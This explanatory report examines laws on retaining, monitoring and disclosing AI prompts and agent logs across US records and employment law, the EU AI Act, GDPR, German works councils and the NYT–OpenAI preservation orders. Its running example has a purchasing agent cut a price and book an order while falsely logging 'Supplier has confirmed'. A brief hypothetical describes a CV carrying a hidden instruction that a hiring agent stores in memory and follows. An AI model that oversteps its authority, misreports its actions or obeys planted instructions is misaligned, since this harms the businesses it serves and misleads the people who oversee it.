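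Marcum's "only if" also goes further than the general test. Under that test, an official who types a prompt at work has "made" it, wherever the vendor stores it, and integration into the agency's systems is only one of six factors. Her relying on the answer to make a decision counts in favour of keeping the exchange. But Marcum's reading fits the list of likely records, which busy staff will probably follow. That list includes only prompts that someone has saved in an agency system and then circulated or used officially.

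So the objection is strong for the official's conversation with the chatbot but weaker for the decision itself. Congress should be able to find out that the agency rejected the application. But it may not be able to find out whether the official asked the chatbot to assess the application or to supply reasons for rejecting it, and the rejection letter could be the same either way.

The intermediary category could also lead officials to delete prompts that an agency has captured. Since the prompt helped to create the letter, an official could conclude that it can be deleted as soon as the letter exists. General Records Schedule 5.2, which defines both short-term categories, excludes records needed as evidence of decision-making. The guidance's summary omits this exclusion, so anyone who relies on the summary alone might delete too much.

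### What people have obtained by asking

Freedom-of-information laws let the public request documents from government bodies. A request covers only the documents that exist when it arrives, so what people can obtain depends largely on retention rules.

A journalist obtained the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then the UK's science and technology minister. Kyle had apparently asked the chatbot to draft a speech, explain complex policy and suggest podcasts to appear on. *Why a journalist could obtain a minister's ChatGPT prompts* attributes the release to Kyle's use of a government device. Under the US guidance, the podcast question might well be a non-record, especially if Kyle never acted on the answer.

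The journalist Nate Sanford obtained extensive ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot logs from city employees in Washington state. According to Poynter's *Is your mayor using ChatGPT?*, the logs showed that city staff in Bellingham had used ChatGPT to help write the city's draft AI policy.

The Bellingham logs are a useful test of Ramzanali and Mullins's objection, although federal record-keeping law doesn't apply to a city. If a federal agency had written its AI policy as Bellingham did, the finished policy would be a record. The prompts would clearly count as records only if someone had saved them in an agency system, but even then an official might have treated them as intermediary and deleted them. A reporter could have obtained the policy without learning how staff wrote it.

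Some US states have simpler rules. In North Carolina, retention requirements apply to records of prompts as well as outputs, according to the UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act*. Officials generally can't destroy a public record unless a retention schedule allows it. They can withhold AI records on the same grounds as any other records, for example if the records come from a criminal investigation or contain confidential social services information. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission also tells agencies to treat AI-assisted records like any other record, according to Godbout's *Navigating the Future of Federal Recordkeeping*.

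An agency may therefore have to keep a prompt for years and still be entitled to refuse a request for it. The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025) tries to reduce the risk of release by requiring personnel to design prompts that won't generate or disclose sensitive information.

People are also making this argument about the White House, where a separate law governs the president's records. Two senior House Democrats are pressing for records of President Trump's use of AI chatbots, according to Dille (2026), in *Trump's AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records*.

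### The EU's duty to generate logs

Some of these arguments don't arise under the EU's AI Act, because its logging duties depend on the kind of system that produced a log, not on whether anyone relied on the log.

The duties cover only high-risk systems. As Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains, a system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a toy, that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I of the act. Or its intended purpose may be listed in Annex III, which includes employment decisions, credit scoring and insurance pricing. An Annex III system isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence a decision.

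Three articles then divide up the work.

Under **Article 12**, a high-risk system must be designed so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* page says these are events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of it in use. The act lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces from a distance. These must be able to log when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result.

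**Article 19** requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep the logs that it controls. The act defines the provider as the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. If the pump company buys an agent from a vendor, the provider is normally that vendor, not OpenAI or Anthropic.

Article 26(6) gives the deployer the same duty for the logs under its control. Providers and deployers must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, mainly data-protection law, provides otherwise. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

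### When the EU duties begin

None of the three logging duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the act's starting date for many high-risk systems. Older guides to the act give the original date, 2 August 2026.

| Type of high-risk system | When the logging duties apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring | From 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I | From 2 August 2028, with exceptions for some products |
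| Systems already on the market or in use on the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly from that date |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

Because the act treats older systems differently, a company that starts using a hiring agent in November 2027 may have no logging duty under it until the agent's design changes significantly. If the vendor later replaced the underlying model, the vendor and the company would have to work out whether that was a significant design change.

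The amendments also narrowed the rules for products. The pump company makes machinery, and the EU has moved its machinery law to a part of Annex I where the logging articles don't apply directly. Any logging duty for an AI safety component in a pump would have to come from machinery law. For products that remain in the main part of the annex, the European Commission can limit the requirements of Articles 12 and 19 where sector law offers at least equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. The Commission can't use this power to limit a deployer's duty to keep logs under Article 26, but that duty covers less if the system generates fewer logs.

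The amendments go further than the original duties in one respect, by letting the AI Office, the EU's specialist AI regulator, order an operator it supervises to keep all data and documents the Office considers necessary to check compliance. The Office supervises, among other things, systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For those companies, such an order could override a routine deletion date, much as a legal hold would.

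### A hiring agent at the pump company

The AI Act would not require anyone to log the overnight work of Dana's agent, even after December 2027, because buying castings is not one of the purposes in Annex III and the agent is not a safety component. Business and tax law would generally require the invoice to be kept, but the vendor could delete the trajectory on whatever schedule it had chosen.

Suppose instead that Dana's hospital stay lasts longer than expected, and the company needs a temporary buyer. An AI agent reads 200 applications and shortlists five people, and a manager chooses one of them. Angene (2026) reports in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a person makes the final choice. The agent would probably meet that test, because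 it removes 195 applicants before the manager sees them.

If the pump company buys a product designed for hiring, the vendor is the provider and must build in the logging. The vendor and the pump company must each keep the logs they control, but neither Article 19 nor Article 26(6) entitles the pump company to a copy of the vendor's logs. The vendor and its model supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply, and the amendments added fines for providers and operators that neglect this.

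The company might instead give the hiring task to its existing purchasing agent. Because this would make the system high-risk, the company would become its provider and take on the obligations in Articles 12 and 19. The original vendor would have to help with documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out changing the product into a high-risk system. I expect many vendors to include that exclusion in their terms.

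Either way, the company would have to check its retention settings, because several of the vendors' default periods are shorter than six months. Even Microsoft's 180-day default for its audit log is one to four days too short, so a company that needed that log to comply would have to extend the period.

Most mid-sized companies have retention policies, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But they often lack proof that the policies cover their particular AI systems and that somebody knows how to retrieve the logs.

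### What a compliant log could leave out

Keeping the hiring agent's logs for six months could meet a retention requirement and still leave investigators short of evidence. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on an attack against an AI agent should contain. It notes that the AI Act prescribes no specific fields for tool calls, changes to an agent's memory or the handing of tasks from one agent to another. Article 12's general purposes might require some of this information, but a provider has to work out which.

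They also warn that six months may be too short when an attacker compromises an agent gradually. Suppose a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV, and the hiring agent saves it to memory as a general preference for candidates from a certain agency. The agent might follow that note for a year. By the time someone noticed, the company could have lawfully deleted the log of the session in which the agent saved it.

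*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* makes a different criticism, that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI systems work together on high-risk tasks. Many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from a reviewer who didn't properly check the work. At the pump company, the log might show that the manager approved the shortlist at 09:02, but not that she believed someone in personnel had already checked the rejected applications.

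That is a strict reading of Article 12, which requires logging events "relevant for" monitoring and doesn't mention roles or understanding. The practical point is still sound, because the act also requires deployers to assign competent people to oversee a high-risk system, and a log that records only what the system did is poor evidence that a deployer has done so.

### Financial firms

US financial regulation contains some of the strictest retention rules likely to apply to AI logs, and most of them predate chatbots. SEC Rule 17a-4 applies to broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. They must keep communications relating to their business, including internal ones, for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. Since the SEC amended the rule in 2022, firms can store electronic records either in a format that nobody can rewrite or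 erase, or in a system whose audit trail lets them recreate the original if someone changes or deletes it.

The rule applies to communications based on their content and doesn't require a firm to log everything its software does. FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, told firms in Regulatory Notice 24-09, published in June 2024, that its rules are technology-neutral and continue to apply when firms use generative AI. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA suggested that firms consider storing prompt and output logs and tracking which version of a model they used and when. For agents, it suggested that firms consider how to track actions and decisions. These suggestions concern good supervision and don't create a new class of record.

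Suppose the purchasing agent worked for a broker-dealer and bought bonds for a client instead of castings. Its email to the client and the client's reply would be business communications, so the firm would have to keep them for three years. It would also have to keep its record of the order. Dana's instruction looks much like an internal message about the firm's business, except that she sent it to software. The agent's line about the client having confirmed isn't addressed to anyone in particular. The rule's wording doesn't make clear whether a firm must keep either, but a cautious firm would keep both, since storage costs little compared with the risk of a fine.

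### Employers in California

Since 1 October 2025, California's Civil Rights Council has required employers to keep automated-decision system data for at least four years after the record is created or the personnel decision is made, whichever is later. The rule applies only to decisions about jobs, and covers systems that help a person decide as well as those that decide alone. The data includes the system's inputs and outputs when the employer uses it, as well as data used to develop or customise it for that employer.

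If the pump company hired its temporary buyer in California, it would have to keep the 200 applications and any scores or rankings the agent produced. It would probably also have to keep the instructions it wrote to adapt the agent to its own hiring. California's rules would not cover the purchasing agent's work on the Brightline order, because that work did not concern anyone's employment. The EU will require employers to buy a system with particular logging features, but California does not.

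An employer could therefore have to keep the same shortlist for at least six months in the EU but at least four years in California. If an applicant suspected discrimination a year later, they should still be able to find the scores in a California employer's files, but an EU employer might have deleted them, perhaps because it had no good reason under data-protection law to keep them longer.

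## Limits on storing and reading workers' conversations

Retention rules set a minimum storage period for some AI logs. Privacy and labour law restrict what an employer may store about its staff, for how long, and who may read it. These restrictions are much tighter in Europe than in the US.

### What people type to an assistant

People tend to include things in prompts that they would leave out of an email, because they don't expect a colleague to read the prompts. Before telling her manager about hospital tests, an employee might ask the company's assistant whether she has to say what the tests are for. The log would then hold her question, her worries about the diagnosis and three drafts of her message, though her manager would receive only one careful sentence.

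A work AI tool might hold personal information such as holiday plans, health questions, job applications and complaints about a manager (Illingworth, 2026, *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that UK employees increasingly use ChatGPT and Copilot to write grievances (formal complaints to an employer). A worker may therefore be drafting a complaint about a company on that company's own system.

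Agents add to what an employer can learn. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data-protection regulator, the AEPD, warns that an agent's memory, metadata and logs can together form a detailed profile of an employee's behaviour. Dana's logs would show what hours she works and which parts of her job she has to ask about.

### Who is responsible under European law

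The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about any identifiable person, which includes most prompts typed at work. The UK has a very similar law. Most duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A processor handles data for the controller and follows its instructions.

The pump company is the controller for Dana's conversations with its agent. According to the AEPD, a vendor that supplies an agent as a service is a processor, and so is any outside model service that receives personal data during the task. The pump company needs a contract that binds the vendor to the company's instructions, and it must document where the data goes. A vendor that uses the logs for its own purposes, such as training its models, takes on a controller's duties for that use.

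Brightline, by contrast, would be a controller in its own right for any personal details that the agent emailed to it.

A controller needs a legal ground for storing a log and for each later use of it. Consent seldom provides one, because staff can't easily refuse their employer. Many employers rely on "legitimate interests" instead. They must identify a clear purpose, show that the processing is necessary for it, and check that the worker's interests don't outweigh their own. The AEPD accepts cybersecurity as a legitimate interest if the processing is necessary and proportionate.

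Some information, such as data about health or trade-union membership, needs a further justification. The agent's note about Dana's hospital visit probably counts as health data. It's hard to see what justification a purchasing system would have for keeping it.

Two other GDPR principles apply once the log exists. Purpose limitation means that a company storing prompts to catch intruders can't simply start using them to rate its buyers' work. Storage limitation means that it can keep the prompts only as long as the purpose requires. The GDPR doesn't set a number of days, so the company has to choose a period and be able to defend it.

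The AEPD suggests applying these principles by setting separate deletion dates for different kinds of data, replacing names in the logs with pseudonyms, and collecting only what the company needs for security and for tracing what happened. When several departments share a model, the agency suggests keeping only the origin and type of each request in the model's own log and putting the content in a separate log for each business process. That way, someone checking purchase orders wouldn't see what the personnel department had asked.

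However, the same guidance tells companies to log which sources an agent consulted and which services it used, partly to prevent abuse by the employees who use the agent. It doesn't recommend logging as little as possible, but it notes that recording everything a person communicates is certain to affect their rights, even if nobody ever steals the recording.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) issued guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023. The guidance requires employers to tell staff about monitoring, choose the least intrusive method and reserve covert monitoring for exceptional circumstances. The ICO also published a report on AI agents in January 2026, but Inside Privacy notes that the report is explicitly not formal guidance. In May 2026, the ICO announced plans for dedicated guidance on agents in 2026/27 (ICO, 2026).

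In 2017, before the chatbot era, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romania's courts had failed to protect the privacy of a salesman named Bărbulescu. In 2007 his employer, a Bucharest company, had shown him 45 pages of his Yahoo Messenger conversations with his brother and his fiancée, then fired him (Fortune, 2017). The court said the Romanian courts should have asked whether he knew in advance that his employer might read his messages, whether it had a good enough reason to do so, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

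The court also held that reading the content of messages needs a stronger justification than monitoring their flow. By that reasoning, the pump company could more easily defend an audit log showing that Dana used the agent at 18:42 than a copy of what she typed.

### What a worker can ask for

Dana can ask the pump company, which normally has a month to respond, for a copy of her personal data. This could help her explain order 8841, because the data would include her own prompts and the parts of the trajectory that concern her. The company could withhold trade secrets and information whose release would harm other people's rights. She might therefore receive her instruction and the agent's note about her, but not clause 7 of the Brightline contract.

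Dana can also ask whether anyone has looked at her data. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a person could find out when and why staff had consulted his data, but not normally which employees had done so. She might therefore learn that someone opened her chats on Thursday for an investigation, but not who.

Other people mentioned in the log also have rights over it. If Dana told the agent that a particular Brightline salesman was hopeless with figures, he could ask the pump company for what it held about him. The AEPD warns that a justified access request could cover a user's prompts, and that companies need systems that can handle such requests from the start.

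The right to erasure has exceptions. Dana would have a good case for deleting the hospital note, since the company has no apparent need for it. The company would also have to tell its vendor to delete the note, though deletion would be harder if the agent had derived memories from it. But the company could refuse to delete data that the law requires it to keep or that it needs for a legal claim, so it could probably keep most of the trajectory while Brightline disputes the order. A court's preservation order can also override deletion requests.

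### Works councils in Germany

In Germany, workers also have collective rights. Staff can elect a works council, and the employer then needs its agreement to introduce technical equipment intended to monitor behaviour or performance, under section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act. Courts have long applied this rule to any equipment capable of monitoring, whatever the employer intends.

Employers largely accept that this rule covers AI. Südwesttextil's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a position paper from a textile employers' association, concedes that the rule applies to any AI system that makes monitoring theoretically possible. The law firm CMS's *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI* gives the example of Copilot writing meeting minutes, which lets others trace who said what. A searchable store of prompts would reveal much more than such minutes do.

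According to Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), the council can enforce this right by taking a dispute to a conciliation committee, which decides whether and on what terms the employer may use the tool. It can also ask a labour court to block the tool's introduction or suspend its use. The employer must pay for any expert help the council needs to assess the system. A newly elected council can also demand a say over a system already in use when it was elected.

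At the pump company, the council might insist on an agreement that lets only two named people search prompts and bars everyone from using them in performance reviews. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2024 that such agreements must meet the GDPR's basic requirements, so they can't give workers less protection than the regulation does.

The Hamburg Labour Court gave an early ruling on ChatGPT on 16 January 2024. Schulke and Papke, whose firm represented the winning side, describe the case in *Germany*. The employer had published guidelines allowing staff to use ChatGPT through private accounts they had to pay for themselves. The group's works council asked for an interim order to block ChatGPT.

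The court refused. It found that private accounts were not equipment for monitoring staff, because the employer couldn't monitor them. Browser records could show who had used ChatGPT, but an agreement with the council already covered those records. The guidelines concerned how people did their work, which the council has no right to decide. The council was entitled only to be informed and consulted.

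Schulke and Papke expect a different legal assessment for company accounts, and the court's reasoning supports them. An administrator can read what staff type into a company workspace, so the court's main reason for refusing the order does not apply there. It also would not apply if the employer captured prompts from private ChatGPT accounts, as Microsoft's Purview tools allow.

The law may soon change. Rhein-Zeitung's *Arbeitgeber* (2026) reported in September that employers find works councils' involvement too slow and sometimes too extensive. IG Metall, the metalworkers' union, replied that the councils needed strengthening, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *IG Metall* (2026). The governing coalition wants to make it easier to introduce AI at work and expects employers and unions to develop proposals. Employers and unions have since agreed on a joint position on AI's economic opportunities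 but not on the councils' role, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026).

### What US law allows

US employers have far more freedom. The main federal law, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, prohibits intercepting communications in transit and accessing stored ones without authorisation, but its exceptions allow most workplace monitoring.

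- **Consent.** Federal law allows interception if one party to the communication agrees. Employers usually get agreement through a computer-use policy that staff accept when they join.
- **Provider.** The company that provides a communications service can authorise access to messages stored on it. In 2003 a federal appeals court applied this exception to Nationwide, an insurer that had searched an agent's email on its own system.

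If the pump company rents a workspace from OpenAI, it is less clear which of them is the provider. This may not matter much in practice, because OpenAI's contract gives administrators access and a well-drafted staff policy would establish workers' consent.

Personal accounts have stronger protection. In a 2008 New York case, a fitness company read a former employee's private emails using login details saved on its computer. The court found that the company had violated the Stored Communications Act. By the same logic, if a manager finds Dana's personal ChatGPT account still logged in on her work laptop, owning the laptop doesn't necessarily give the company permission to read her chats.

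A few states require notice of monitoring. New York employers that monitor email, phone calls or internet use must tell new staff in writing and have them acknowledge it. Connecticut and Delaware have similar laws. These laws don't give workers a right to refuse the monitoring, and New York's fine for a first offence is at most $500. Since 2023, California has gone further by letting workers at larger businesses ask to see and delete their personal information, subject to exceptions.

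Labour law can limit what an employer looks for. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees, though not supervisors, when they act together over pay or conditions, with or without a union. Employers may not spy on such activity or give the impression of doing so. If Dana asked the assistant to help her and four colleagues write a joint letter about overtime, searching for that letter could break the law. The protection would be less certain if she asked only about her own overtime.

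In a 2022 memo, the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, proposed a tougher approach to electronic monitoring. Her successor withdrew the memo in February 2025.

### Dismissals over AI conversations

On 30 September 2026, Illingworth wrote that no employer had been shown to have read what someone typed into a company AI tool and disciplined them for it. A Dutch case less than two months later nearly fit this description. IBTimes UK's *Boss Checks Sick Worker's Laptop, Finds $55,000 ChatGPT Severance Chats* (2026) reported that an employer had dismissed a consultant on sick leave after finding his conversations with ChatGPT about negotiating severance. The court ruled that the chats did not justify immediate dismissal and awarded him £6,517.42.

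The employer found those chats on a laptop rather than by searching a company AI workspace, so Illingworth's statement may still be true. But the statement is weak evidence that such searches are rare, because a dismissed worker may never learn what prompted the decision and many disputes end in private settlements.

Other dismissals have been about workers' use of AI, not employers reading their conversations. 中国之声's *员工使用AI辅助办公遭辞退，法院判了！* (2026), a Chinese state radio report, describes an insurer that fired a legal employee for uploading a table of audit findings to an outside AI platform. A Beijing court ordered the company to continue her contract. A manager had recommended the tool, no company rule banned it, and the company couldn't show that she had leaked anything. In Australia, a software developer lost an unfair dismissal case that Information Age describes as partly about AI-assisted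 emails over a bullying complaint. He had sent the emails to his employer, so nobody needed to search a log to find them.

A UK case about WhatsApp may be a better guide to how a tribunal would treat private material in AI logs. Managers at Thermoelectric Conversion Systems read a finance administrator's personal messages on her work computer and used them in disciplinary proceedings. She resigned and won around £8,000 for unfair dismissal, according to HR Grapevine's *Employee unfairly dismissed after boss read WhatsApp messages about 'steamy' audiobook* (2026). The company had also stopped her chosen union companion from participating properly in the hearing. The judge, quoted in GB News' *Finance worker wins £8,000 payout after quitting her job*, accepted that the person searching had a legitimate reason to look for work material, but said that this did not justify reading "obviously personal"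 messages.

This would be harder to apply to AI logs, because one conversation can mix work and private matters. Dana gave the instruction to order castings and her reason for being away on Wednesday in the same message, so an investigator who read about the order would also learn about the hospital.

### Whether monitoring changes what people ask

Workers may ask different questions if they know that someone could read their prompts, but the best-known research on this effect is only indirectly relevant. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. Those readers may have feared their government, but many workers may worry more about a manager who decides their pay. However, workers can often ask private questions on their own phones, which may reduce the effect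 on what they learn.

Research on workplace monitoring has focused on performance and stress. In a 2022 meta-analysis of 94 samples, Ravid and colleagues found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance, and found that it slightly increases stress. These findings don't establish how monitoring affects what people ask an AI assistant.

The effect could also harm the employer. Someone who has clicked on a suspicious link should ask for help immediately, but might hesitate if the question would be stored under their name. An employer that reads logs for security could then hear about fewer mistakes.

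### Searching every log for "grievance"

Suppose a warehouse worker leaves the pump company, and her friend tells the head of personnel that a supervisor had been harassing the worker. The head of personnel asks an administrator to search everyone's AI conversations for the word "grievance".

The results might include a fitter's unfinished complaint about his manager, a union representative's notes on shift patterns, a personnel officer's revision of the complaints procedure, and the log of an agent that opened an old case file. The search would miss a message such as "he keeps standing too close to me". If the administrator used Microsoft's option to add the 12 hours of conversation around each match, the results could also include the fitter's questions about his blood pressure.

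The employer has a serious argument for reading workers' conversations. It has a duty to deal with harassment, and victims often don't report it. The conversations are on its own system, and it may have told staff that it could read them. Logs can also show that a password was stolen or an agent hijacked, and financial firms have to supervise their employees' communications.

The workers' best reply is that this search finds people who complain, whether or not anyone has harassed them. The fitter's manager could learn about the complaint before the fitter decides to make it. Most security work also doesn't require reading everyone's chats. An audit log can show a login from an unfamiliar country, and automated checks can flag a suspicious tool call for someone to examine.

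The employer could offer to restrict the results to a small team outside the warehouse. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) proposes something similar for agents, giving developers, auditors and the people affected different views of the same log. This would help, but workers would need a way to check that the company kept its promise and to challenge it if not. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers and public documents on agents. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37 of them, but a way to contest an agent's actions was clearly visible in only one. Companies may have procedures they don't publish, so the gap in practice could be smaller.

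An employer could reasonably tell staff to use their own phones for private matters such as holiday plans, but this works less well for complaints about work, which often rely on rotas, payslips and emails from the manager concerned. A worker who pastes these documents into a personal ChatGPT account takes them outside the company's control, which its security team wants to prevent.

In Europe, the company would struggle to defend the search. It has a good reason to investigate, but it could begin by interviewing the friend and the former employee. If it had stored the logs only for security, it would also have to justify using them for a new purpose. A German employer would need a works agreement that allowed such searches.

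In the US, the search would probably be legal under communications law if the company had given notice and searched only company accounts. Reading the union representative's notes could violate labour law, and punishing anyone for a harassment complaint found this way could be unlawful retaliation.

A narrower search would serve the employer better in either place. Someone outside the warehouse's management could search the warehouse team's messages from the weeks before the worker left for the supervisor's name, and record which conversations they opened. That search would not bring up the fitter's complaint, and it could find a message that names the supervisor but doesn't use the word "grievance".

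## How logs are preserved and demanded in lawsuits

If the former warehouse worker sued the pump company over the harassment, the company would no longer decide alone which conversations to search. Her lawyers could demand logs, and a judge could penalise the company for losing them. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in US federal courts, have no special rules for AI, so the rules for emails and spreadsheets also apply to prompts.

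### What the federal rules require

An organisation has a duty to preserve evidence once it knows, or reasonably should know, that a lawsuit is coming. A letter making a claim can trigger this duty, according to Subject to Inquiry, a blog by the law firm McGuireWoods. The duty covers anything potentially relevant, even if the company's retention schedule doesn't treat it as a record. A company might therefore have to keep a chat that it was free to delete the day before.

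To meet its duty to preserve evidence, a company issues a legal hold. It tells the people who may have evidence to keep it, and its IT staff switch off any automatic deletion that would destroy it. The company must look wherever relevant evidence is likely to be, but it doesn't have to save every document. McGuireWoods warns that a standard notice listing email, documents and databases may not cover AI conversations, and advises companies to name prompts, outputs, chat logs and metadata in it.

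Once the case is under way, each side can demand information from the other in a stage called discovery. Rule 34 lets a party request electronically stored information in any medium, which covers a trajectory. The other side normally has 30 days to respond and can object.

Under Rule 26(b)(1), a party can get information only if it is relevant to a claim or defence and not covered by legal privilege, which protects some communications with lawyers. The request must also be proportional. Judges consider the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much it would help to resolve the case, and whether the burden outweighs the benefit. In a dispute over order 8841, a judge would probably make the pump company hand over the agent's trajectory for that night, but not every conversation its buyers had that year.

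Rule 37(e) applies when a party loses electronic evidence it should have preserved because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, and the evidence can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge can order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure the harm, such as letting that side tell the jury about the loss. The judge can tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or decide the case against that party, only if it meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. Carelessness isn't enough.

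### How a 30-day default can defeat a hold

Suppose Dana gave her instruction on 1 September 2026, the agent's vendor deletes its logs after 30 days, and Brightline later sues in a US federal court.

| Date | Event | Vendor's log of the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Dana tells the agent to order 4,000 castings | Contains her instruction |
| 2 September | The agent cuts the price and books order 8841 | Complete; the 30 days begin |
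| 25 September | Brightline delivers, with an invoice for €164,800 at the old price | 23 days old |
| 29 September | A Brightline salesman says on the phone that he never agreed to a new price, and the pump company withholds payment | 27 days old |
| 2 October | The vendor's software deletes the log | Gone |
| 12 October | Brightline's lawyers threaten to sue | Gone |
| 14 October | The pump company issues a legal hold | Gone |

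The pump company may have done nothing wrong. If its duty to preserve the log began with the lawyers' letter, Rule 37(e) doesn't apply, because the vendor had already deleted the log in the ordinary course of business. Brightline would argue that the duty began on 29 September, when the company learned that its supplier disputed the price and decided not to pay. The company would then have had three days to contact the vendor. Most arguments over invoices never reach court, so a judge could reasonably choose either date. McGuireWoods notes that courts don't yet seem to have decided which steps are reasonable for AI logs.

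The company's own systems would still contain the order, the price change, the email to Brightline and the automatic reply, so the judge could see that the agent placed the order before anyone had agreed to the price. But a company that lets its logs expire can lose evidence that would help its defence. Here, the pump company would lose the line "Supplier has confirmed. Booking now.", which could have suggested a mistake rather than an attempt to force through a lower price.

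### Logs that an AI vendor holds

The pump company never had that log on its own servers. Rule 34 covers information in a party's "possession, custody, or control", and control can extend to information that someone else stores. A company can't refuse to produce its paper files just because they are in a rented warehouse. Some federal courts ask whether the company has a legal right to obtain the information, while others also accept a practical ability to get it.

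One argument for applying this rule to logs held by AI vendors is based on the contract. If an employer can export its logs, or tell the vendor to stop deleting them, it can get them as easily as its own email. If the rule didn't cover logs held by vendors, companies could put evidence out of reach by outsourcing its storage. OpenAI's position in the copyright litigation described below supports applying the rule to employers. It has told the court that it lacks possession, custody or control of ChatGPT Enterprise logs, according to MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI*. If OpenAI doesn't control them, the customer probably does.

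An employer that only licenses an AI tool didn't design it and doesn't run the servers. McGuireWoods suggests that courts may treat such companies differently from OpenAI, which built the product whose logs it had to preserve. Customers also can't access some logs themselves, such as the abuse monitoring logs that OpenAI deletes on its own schedule. An employer may be able to ask for those as a favour, but a small customer has little chance of getting a large vendor to agree.

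Whether an employer controls a log probably depends on the kind of log. An employer would struggle to deny control of workspace chats that its administrators can export. It would have a good argument that it doesn't control a model provider's monitoring logs, and under zero data retention those logs might not exist.

A contractual right to an outside vendor's trajectory is useful to the pump company, but it probably also obliges the company to preserve the log and give it to Brightline. Without that right, the company can say that it has nothing to produce. Brightline could then send the vendor a subpoena, a legal demand to someone outside the lawsuit, but the vendor may no longer have the log.

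### The order to stop deleting ChatGPT conversations

The largest dispute over AI logs began on 27 December 2023, when The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copying millions of its articles. Other news organisations and authors sued too, and a federal court in Manhattan now handles the cases together. OpenAI says training on the articles is fair use, an exception in US copyright law. The ChatGPT logs matter because they could show how often the chatbot repeats articles to its users, which lawyers in the case call regurgitation.

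On 23 January 2024, the Times asked OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's outputs, according to a court filing by the News Plaintiffs (2026). A year later, the news organisations asked for a court order. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles discovery in the case, at first refused to order "wholesale preservation" and told the two sides to discuss privacy and the technical problems.

On 13 May 2025, after another letter from the news organisations, she ordered OpenAI to save, and store separately, any output logs that it would otherwise have erased from then on. The order covered chats that users had chosen to delete and data that privacy laws might require OpenAI to erase.

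Ten days later, OpenAI (2025) filed a brief asking the judge to withdraw the order. It argued that people used ChatGPT for household budgets, wedding vows and business plans, and relied on being able to delete what they typed. The news organisations themselves estimated that only 0.006% of the data might be relevant. OpenAI compared the order to stopping every Gmail user from deleting emails in case some of them had copied an article. It also said it saw no evidence that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls deleted more chats than anyone else.

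OpenAI proposed to test that last point by providing two anonymised random samples for experts to compare. One would contain only chats it normally kept, and the other would also include chats due for deletion. The news organisations rejected the proposal.

The privacy argument is serious, since the order overrode the choices of millions of people who had no part in the lawsuit. The relevance argument is weaker than the small percentage makes it seem. OpenAI had tens of billions of conversations, so 0.006% of them would be at least 600,000. Once OpenAI erased chats, no one could compare them with the saved ones, so there was a good reason to stop deletion at least until the experts had taken a sample.

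The order lasted about four and a half months. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted data on 26 September 2025, but required it to keep what it had already set aside. The agreement left out conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). OpenAI must also keep saving the outputs of accounts that the two sides agreed on.

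OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) describes the order as covering API content as well as consumer chats, so it affected businesses too. A company whose agent ran on the API without zero data retention could have expected its content to be deleted after 30 days, but a lawsuit between other companies extended that period indefinitely.

### The order for 20 million conversations

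Preserving the logs didn't give the news organisations access to them. They asked for a sample of 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million and said it would remove names and other identifying details. The news organisations accepted but reserved the right to ask for more.

In October 2025, OpenAI changed its position and offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the news organisations' work. The news organisations asked the court for the whole sample, and Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce it on 7 November.

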